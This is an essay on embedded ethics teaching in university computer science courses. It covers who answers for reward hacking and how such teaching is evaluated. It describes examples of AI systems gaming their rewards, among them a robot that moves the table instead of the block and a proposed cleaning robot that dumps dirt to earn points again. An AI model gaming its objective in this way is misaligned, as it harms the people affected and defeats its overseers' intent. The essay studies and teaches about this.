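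Goetze based his class partly on an earlier module for CS 181, Harvard's machine learning course. *Moral Responsibility in Development* (Lasater-Guttmann, 2023) describes how students play developers building a program like the one that used health spending to measure medical need. They choose a way to estimate need, decide what their company will do with the predictions, and define success and failure. They learn that the outcome was a failure only after making these choices. They then draw the chain of decisions that led to it and discuss who was responsible for the harm and who had a duty to prevent it.

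For homework, students do the same with a different case and suggest two alternatives for each morally relevant decision. This design reduces hindsight bias because students choose a proxy before they know the outcome. A student who chose spending then has to explain her own mistake. Lasater-Guttmann recommends telling future classes more about why the real company used cost, which was the most contested part of the case.

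This module is the closest of the Harvard modules described here to a lesson on who is responsible for a misspecified objective, but the health program did what its developers had asked. In a case of reward hacking, students would also have to decide how far the developers should have foreseen the system's strategy.

### Reward hacking at Stanford

Stanford's introductory AI course, CS 221, covers reward hacking. In autumn 2023, *The AI Alignment Problem*, by Caldwell, Kwak and Rivera, used the example of a robot that was supposed to move a block to a target position on a table and learned to move the table instead. The paper traces such failures to misspecified rewards and to assumptions that fail when the system interacts with its environment in new ways. It also cites ChatGPT inventing court cases for a lawyer who had asked for precedents. This example is less convincing because it does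 not show that ChatGPT was rewarded for inventing cases, so it may have been an ordinary error.

The slides also cover negative side effects, such as a robot that splashes pedestrians as it drives past or an AI system that replaces every worker in an industry. The company that buys the AI system may want to replace those workers, so the job losses are a side effect only if the system is judged by more than the company's wishes.

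The slides adapt three approaches from Gabriel to help students decide which values a system should follow. Designers can start from human rights and international law. They can ask what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in society. They can also combine people's views through voting and discussion. For self-driving cars, this might mean following California's testing rules, asking whether the cars are more likely to hit pedestrians with darker skin, or holding a vote on regulation. The approaches can conflict. Most voters might accept a small increase in danger for a minority in return for faster journeys, but people behind the veil of ignorance would be more cautious because they might belong to that minority.

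In the spring 2024 lecture, Deng and Rivera move on from the racing boat to two technical remedies. One is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the designer limits harm separately from rewarding the task. Training maximises the expected reward, J_R, while keeping the expected harm, J_C, at or below a limit d. For the boat, J_C could be the expected number of collisions per race, with a limit of one. The boat would then have to stop crashing repeatedly, but it could still circle in the lagoon and never finish. Deng and Rivera likewise warn that unsafe behaviour may emerge that the constraints do not cover.

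The other remedy is to train a reward model on human judgements. This can capture things that are hard to write down as rules, but the constraints are implicit, and the system can learn to exploit the reward model. Deng and Rivera ask students who gives the feedback and whether the company pays them properly. They cite a Time report that OpenAI used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. A company can therefore wrong the people who help make an objective, as well as those the system later affects.

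By winter 2026, Stanford's reinforcement learning course, CS 234, was giving more attention to people other than the user. In *Value Alignment*, Hu (2026) asks students to imagine many people using AI agents to buy concert tickets at the best price. Each agent may do what its owner wants, but together the agents can push prices up sharply and give some buyers an unfair advantage.

Hu contrasts writing moral principles into the reward with learning morality from examples. A badly stated principle can lead to what he calls moral "reward hacking", and he asks students how a system told to maximise total happiness might surprise its makers. One possible answer is that it keeps everyone on drugs. With learning from examples, a car trained on human drivers may never see how to respond when its brakes fail, and the majority's habits may outweigh minority values. Hu also suggests giving people who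 are affected by the system but do not use it a continuing say in its values. His slides do not cover who is accountable if the system still fails.

### Who answers for a hacked reward

Students can learn about rewards and about responsibility without connecting the two. Harvard's ride-share class and Stanford's lectures cover which objective is just or how to avoid a bad result. The classes on responsibility mostly use other cases, such as a poisoned dog, a social network and a car crash.

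A single course can teach engineers' responsibilities separately from the problem of wrong objectives. *Thinking Responsibly About AI Systems* (Wells, 2023) describes a module for CS 182, Harvard's general AI course, in autumn 2021. The students had already had lectures on fairness and value alignment. Wells then taught responsibility through a tool that predicts child abuse and neglect, and asked how choices about data, design and deployment affect people. At Stanford, the Embedded Ethics module list *Artificial Intelligence* includes a lecture on AI and society that covers reward hacking and is labelled "Responsibilities of Engineers", but the summary does not connect the two. An assignment in another course asks students to reflect on their responsibilities as engineers after studying the failed launch of the Ariane 5 rocket, which involved a number too large for the software to store.

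Some newer courses come closer to teaching these responsibilities. In 2025, students in a Harvard course on AI planning discussed a 2023 crash in San Francisco. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a self-driving car, which then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over is usually the right response to a collision, so the case resembles a rule that works until its designers' assumptions fail. According to the Harvard Gazette, students talked about how to design and train such systems better. Another Harvard course that year included a module on the responsibilities of companies that make chatbots.

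*Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes an assignment that covers responsibility for an AI system's objective. Students play Universal Paperclips, a browser game in which an AI system pursues paperclip production at the expense of everything else, and then write two to three pages responding to five prompts. In one prompt, students consider whether an agent that perfectly fulfils its utility function can be called evil, or whether its designers are responsible. This is the right question, but the game doesn't show students who the designers were, what they knew or who could have stopped them. The prompt also leaves out managers, testers and customers.

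None of the published Harvard or Stanford materials described here uses a case of reward hacking to raise the question of who should be held responsible. Individual teachers may well raise it in discussion. But a student who learns only the technical side could come to see reward hacking as a system fault and never ask who accepted the risk.

### A possible class exercise

A course could connect ethics to technical work by building on assignments that students already do. In Stanford's *CS224R Spring 2025 Homework 2* (2025), for example, students design reward functions for a simulated agent and watch how its behaviour changes. A similar assignment could involve a robot that cleans a hospital ward and earns one point for each unit of dirt it picks up.

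The robot needs 40 steps to clean up the ward's 20 units of dirt, and a shift lasts 200 steps. If it stops once the ward is clean, it earns 20 points. But it can also empty its bin onto the floor in one step and pick up the same dirt in 20 more, earning another 20 points. It has time to do this seven times, then empty the bin again and pick up 12 units before the shift ends. It finishes with 20 + 140 + 12 = 172 points and leaves 8 units of dirt on the floor. In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig warn about a vacuum cleaner that does much the same, so the students may have read about the trick.

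Before they train the robot, students write down how the reward might fail. In class, the instructor describes an invented accident in which a patient slipped on the dirt and broke a hip. Students also learn what the people involved did. The designer wrote the reward in two days and never looked for exploits. The tester ran trials of only 40 steps, in which the robot cleaned the floor perfectly and had no time to do anything else. A nurse reported that the robot was emptying its bin onto the floor, but a manager closed her report because the robot's score was the highest yet.

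| Minutes | Task |
|---|---|
| 10 | Each student writes down who should answer for the accident and why |
| 20 | Groups draw the chain of decisions and judge what each person controlled and should have known |
| 15 | The instructor changes one fact at a time, and the groups revise their judgements |
| 10 | Groups decide who must now stop the robots, inform the patient and repair the reward |
| 15 | Each student writes, as the designer, to a manager who wants the robots back at work tomorrow |
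| 5 | The class compares its judgements with the predictions from the homework |

Changing the facts of the case shows students which facts their judgements depend on. If the nurse had never reported the problem, the manager would have a better excuse, but the designer would not. The designer would have a better excuse if no one had ever known a system to undo its own work for a reward. Whatever the groups decide about blame, the patient still needs an explanation and someone still has to switch the robots off. To fix the reward, students could deduct a point for each unit of dirt the robot drops. The robot would then lose 20 points by emptying the bin and earn them back by picking up the dirt, so repeating the trick would gain nothing.

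The students made their predictions before they heard about the accident, so the class can use those predictions to check for hindsight bias, just as investigators could consult engineers who had not heard about the refund trick. The instructor should collect the predictions as part of an ordinary technical homework assignment, because students who expect an ethics class will look harder for a hidden problem.

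Instructors can grade students' reasoning rather than their verdicts. A good answer names a person and a decision instead of blaming "the AI", judges that person only on what they could have known at the time, and separates blame from the duty to put things right. The Harvard programme found that students who are used to problems with one correct answer often struggle when several answers are acceptable. Instructors could help by showing them two good answers that reach different conclusions.

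*The AI Policy Module* (Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues, 2025) argues that computing students also need to learn about regulation, which this exercise does not cover. In a second class, students could work out what the patient would have to prove in court. Writing the message to the manager gives students some practice at the part of the problem that Lattman found missing, but refusing a real manager, who could fire them, would be harder.

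## Whether the teaching changes what engineers do

Supporters of embedded ethics hope that engineers who discussed harmful designs as students will object to one at work. Most evaluations look at what students say about themselves shortly after a module, which is much easier to measure.

### Interest and confidence

The strongest evidence comes from *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses*, a 2022 paper by Diane Horton, Sheila McIlraith and colleagues at the University of Toronto. In early 2021 they added two modules on Covid-19 contact tracing to a programming course and compared its students with those in another course at the same level that had no modules. At the start and end of the study, both groups answered six questions, with a maximum total score of 42, about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them.

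*Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, a reader's summary, reports that the average score of the 217 students who had the modules rose from 28.1 to 32.4, while the average of the 624 others rose from 27.9 to 28.2. The first group gained 3.9 points more, or about two-thirds of a point per question. The difference is nearly 0.6 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores vary between students). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average student with the modules finished above about 73 per cent of the comparison group.

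The two groups started with nearly equal scores, so greater initial interest does not explain the gap. But the researchers did not assign students at random, and the comparison group had a higher proportion of women (38 per cent against 24). Something else about the course could also have contributed. Because the second module came in week 12, the final survey could not show whether the gain would last.

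A 2023 follow-up tested repeated modules. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: a first module again increased students' confidence, but students who had several in one semester reported no more confidence than those who had one. Scores fell between semesters, and a new module brought them back to their earlier level. The Toronto team concludes in its abstract, on the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* page, that a modest number of modules spread over a degree may be enough to sustain the effect. That would help a department with a small budget, but engineers get no more modules after they graduate unless an employer provides them.

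*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, by Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, studied five courses at Northeastern University in autumn 2021. The modules lasted at most two class periods. Before and after the modules, students rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5, and 189 of the 416 students returned a usable pair of surveys. Kopec later became director of Harvard's programme.

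| Statement (shortened) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at several points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling, I was confident that I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

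The largest change, on the first statement, was roughly 0.4 standard deviations, and the other three target statements moved by less than 0.2. The last statement is a check, because it concerns the time before students enrolled and a module could not change the true answer. Agreement with it still rose by 0.08, as much as it did for considering moral implications. When the researchers compared each change with the change on the check, only the first and third statements still showed a statistically significant effect. There was also little room for improvement on moral implications, where 64 per cent of students had already given the strongest possible answer.

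Students then rated the module's benefits, with averages between 3.9 and 4.2 for benefits such as noticing ethical implications and being motivated to address them, but only 2.6 for better programming skills. Kopec and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that students were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. It is evidence that students didn't agree with everything, but a polite student might still credit an ethics class with improving her ethics. The study also had no comparison group.

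### Recognising a problem and acting on it

In a third Toronto study, published in 2024, researchers examined whether students on work placements recognised ethical issues there and whether the modules had helped them respond. The team says its results suggest a positive effect but need further assessment. In the University of Toronto's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics*, Horton says more confidently that students are "better able to identify ethical issues arising in their work".

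The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* page quotes one student who says they handled personal data more carefully and another who says they paid for accessibility features that nobody had requested. These accounts are the closest thing to evidence about conduct, but the programme chose which ones to publish. A student who reports more ethical issues at work may have noticed more, had a job with more of them, or learned to call familiar problems "ethical".

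Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about an actual decision, where to apply for a job. All came from institutions that taught some AI ethics. Most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues. Many who had applied to a company whose conduct conflicted with their stated concerns said that unethical workplaces were impossible to avoid or that they needed the money. One said they would accept an internship from even the most unethical employer to avoid homelessness.

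The survey had no comparison group, so this result does not show that the teaching failed. The same students might have cared even less without it. Choosing an employer is also different from behaving well on the job, since an engineer who joins a company with military contracts can still refuse to falsify a safety test.

Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States for *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*. Those who had taken a dedicated ethics course scored higher on some measures of ethical reflection and of their ability to act, but they also believed more strongly that technology alone can solve social problems. An engineer with that belief might respond to a bad reward function by adding another term when she ought to ask whether the system should exist. The survey cannot show that the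 courses caused either difference, and the researchers did not ask about embedded modules.

Researchers have given less attention to the quality of students' reasoning. Kopec and colleagues did not test it, partly because marking arguments takes a lot of work and existing tests were designed for other purposes. Abdalla and colleagues describe a study in which students on a computing ethics course considered dilemmas such as whether to deliver possibly buggy software to meet a deadline. Few used the ethical theories they had been taught. This is a weak criticism of the course, since people can reason well about a deadline without citing an ethical theory.

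Newer evaluations have not shown whether the teaching changes what engineers do. Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025) added ethics assignments to three courses at Virginia Tech and examined students' confidence and their opinions of the content. According to *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, the movement's deepest claim is that graduates will reason ethically about the systems they build, and there is no known test of that claim for theory courses.

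### Why surveys and ungraded essays are weak evidence

Suppose a student rates her confidence in raising an ethical concern at six out of seven. Nobody in the classroom can fire her, so she is rating what she would do when speaking up doesn't put her job at risk. The disconnection engineer, by contrast, had a manager who wanted to launch next month. Confidence also may not track skill, because a good module may make a student less confident by teaching her how hard it is to foresee harm.

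Students can usually guess which answers their teachers hope for, and at Toronto and Northeastern the people running the programme also evaluated it. Hypothetical dilemmas, such as those in the experiment on the ACM Code, avoid some of these problems but still measure only what people say they would do.

Some students skip ungraded assignments and others rush them, so poor essays may reflect low effort and good ones may come from students who already cared about ethics. Grading encourages effort but also alerts students to look for an ethical problem, whereas at work nobody tells an engineer that her reward function contains one.

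A module's effect on a course also depends on how many students attend. Lattman reports that about 50 of nearly 200 students came to the module in Harvard's CS 51. If a module raised the scores of those 50 by 0.6 standard deviations and did nothing for the other 150, the average gain for the course would be 0.15. Surveying only the students who came would give a gain four times as large.

### What critics think is missing

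Harvard students have complained that the modules are peripheral. In Wang's *Beyond Embedding Ethics* (2023), a column in the Harvard Crimson, one student says she skipped a module because its assignment was not graded, and another says nobody graded his essay. Kopec replied that the programme depends on computer science professors who have limited time. He would like Harvard to fund faculty posts in both departments for people who would teach whole courses on computing ethics.

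Lattman wanted the CS 51 module to help with preventing harm and responding to a manager's order. Other students told Lattman that the programme's questions were too easy or that the philosophers did not know the technical material well enough. Some liked the modules, and the professor of one course pointed out that his students had modelled ideas of fairness mathematically for homework. These views come from two articles in a student newspaper, which are not enough to establish how common each view is. But the lack of help with managers' orders is a real omission, and working engineers describe something similar. *Learning about ethics and equity in engineering experience of early career engineers* reports interviews in which many of the 13 participants felt unprepared for ethical and interpersonal challenges in their jobs.

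Ferdman and Ratti (2024) make a more theoretical criticism in *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*. They argue that embedded programmes rarely specify what students should be able to do afterwards, and that they confuse how an individual engineer should behave with what a society should decide together. They would divide a module into three parts. The "ethical" part sets the goal of making ethical reasoning habitual through practice, just as students learn to code by coding. The "moral" part covers the engineer's own conduct, and the "political" part covers decisions that citizens have to make through their institutions.

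An engineer who finds that a self-driving car's software detects pedestrians with darker skin less reliably has a moral duty to correct this. But she has no special authority to settle the political question of how much risk pedestrians should bear so that passengers arrive sooner. A module that covers only the first kind of problem could leave her thinking that a conscientious engineer can choose the right collision penalty alone.

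The distinction is useful, but a single class can hardly teach all three parts well. Ferdman and Ratti also suggest judging a course more by its planned activities for building good habits than by its content. That would help a teacher design the course, but students can do many exercises without forming a habit, so someone still has to check what they do later.

Another criticism is that people often behave badly for reasons other than ignorance of ethics. The psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick argue that people violate principles they already hold because they stop seeing a decision as a moral one, for example by describing it in euphemisms. A team might call a false promise of a refund an "early resolution". If this is right, teachers should spend less time on principles and more on getting students to describe plainly what a system does to people.

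Defenders answer that nobody expected one class to be enough. Alison Simmons, who co-founded the Harvard programme, told Lattman that she hopes repeated modules will have an effect, and that the proof will be students' work in industry. This is a fair reply to anyone who judges the programme by one dull lecture. The Toronto follow-up gives only limited support to the idea that repetition helps, because confidence returned to its earlier level after a new module but did not rise above it. However, a survey of confidence would miss a habit that grew stronger while confidence stayed flat.

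### A trial that counts repairs

A better test would give students a flawed objective without telling them that anything is wrong. Several universities could randomly assign half of the parallel sections of an introductory machine learning course to a module on who is responsible for a misspecified reward, and the other half to a technical class of the same length. Both groups need a class because extra teaching time might itself improve students' work.

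Months later, in another course, each student would receive the code for a system that manages a clinic's waiting list. The system is rewarded for lowering the average wait of the people on the list, and it is allowed to remove patients who don't answer a call, so it has learned to call those who have waited longest at times when they rarely pick up. The student would have to make training run faster and return the code with a short note to a project lead. The instructions wouldn't mention ethics, but the logs would show which patients were removed.

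Markers who do not know which class a student took would record whether she reported the flaw to the project lead or repaired the reward. Afterwards, the researchers would ask every student whether she had seen a problem, to separate those who missed the flaw from those who saw it and kept quiet, because the two groups need different teaching. Some students should get a version with a sound reward, to check whether the module merely makes people raise more false alarms. An ethics board would have to approve the concealment, and the flaw should not affect anyone's grade.

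Suppose that 30 per cent of students would report or repair the flaw without the module, and that the researchers want to detect a rise to 45 per cent. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of students needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.45 − 0.30)²

n = 7.84 × 0.4575 ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 160

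The study needs more students than this because the researchers would assign whole sections, and students in the same section share a teacher and talk to each other, so their results are partly alike. The standard correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of students per section and r measures how alike their results are. With 25 students per section and r at 0.05, which is only a guess, the multiplier is 2.2. Each group then needs about 350 students, or 15 sections after rounding up, which makes 30 sections and 750 students in all. The study would also need additional students for the sound reward and to replace those who never take the second course.

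Northeastern's study had seven sections, so one university would probably need partners or several years to get enough sections. Smaller effects would be much harder to find. Detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent would take about 1,370 students per group, even before the correction for sections. Toronto is large enough, with more than 10,000 enrolments a year in courses with modules, but it planned to give every computing student modules each year, which leaves no untreated group. It could still compare different modules, such as one on reward functions and one on privacy.

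The trial could also test what Lattman found missing. When a student reports the flaw, the project lead could reply that the clinic wants the system tonight and tell her to leave the reward alone. The researchers would then count how many students hand over the code anyway. The trial would probably overstate how many would refuse a real employer.
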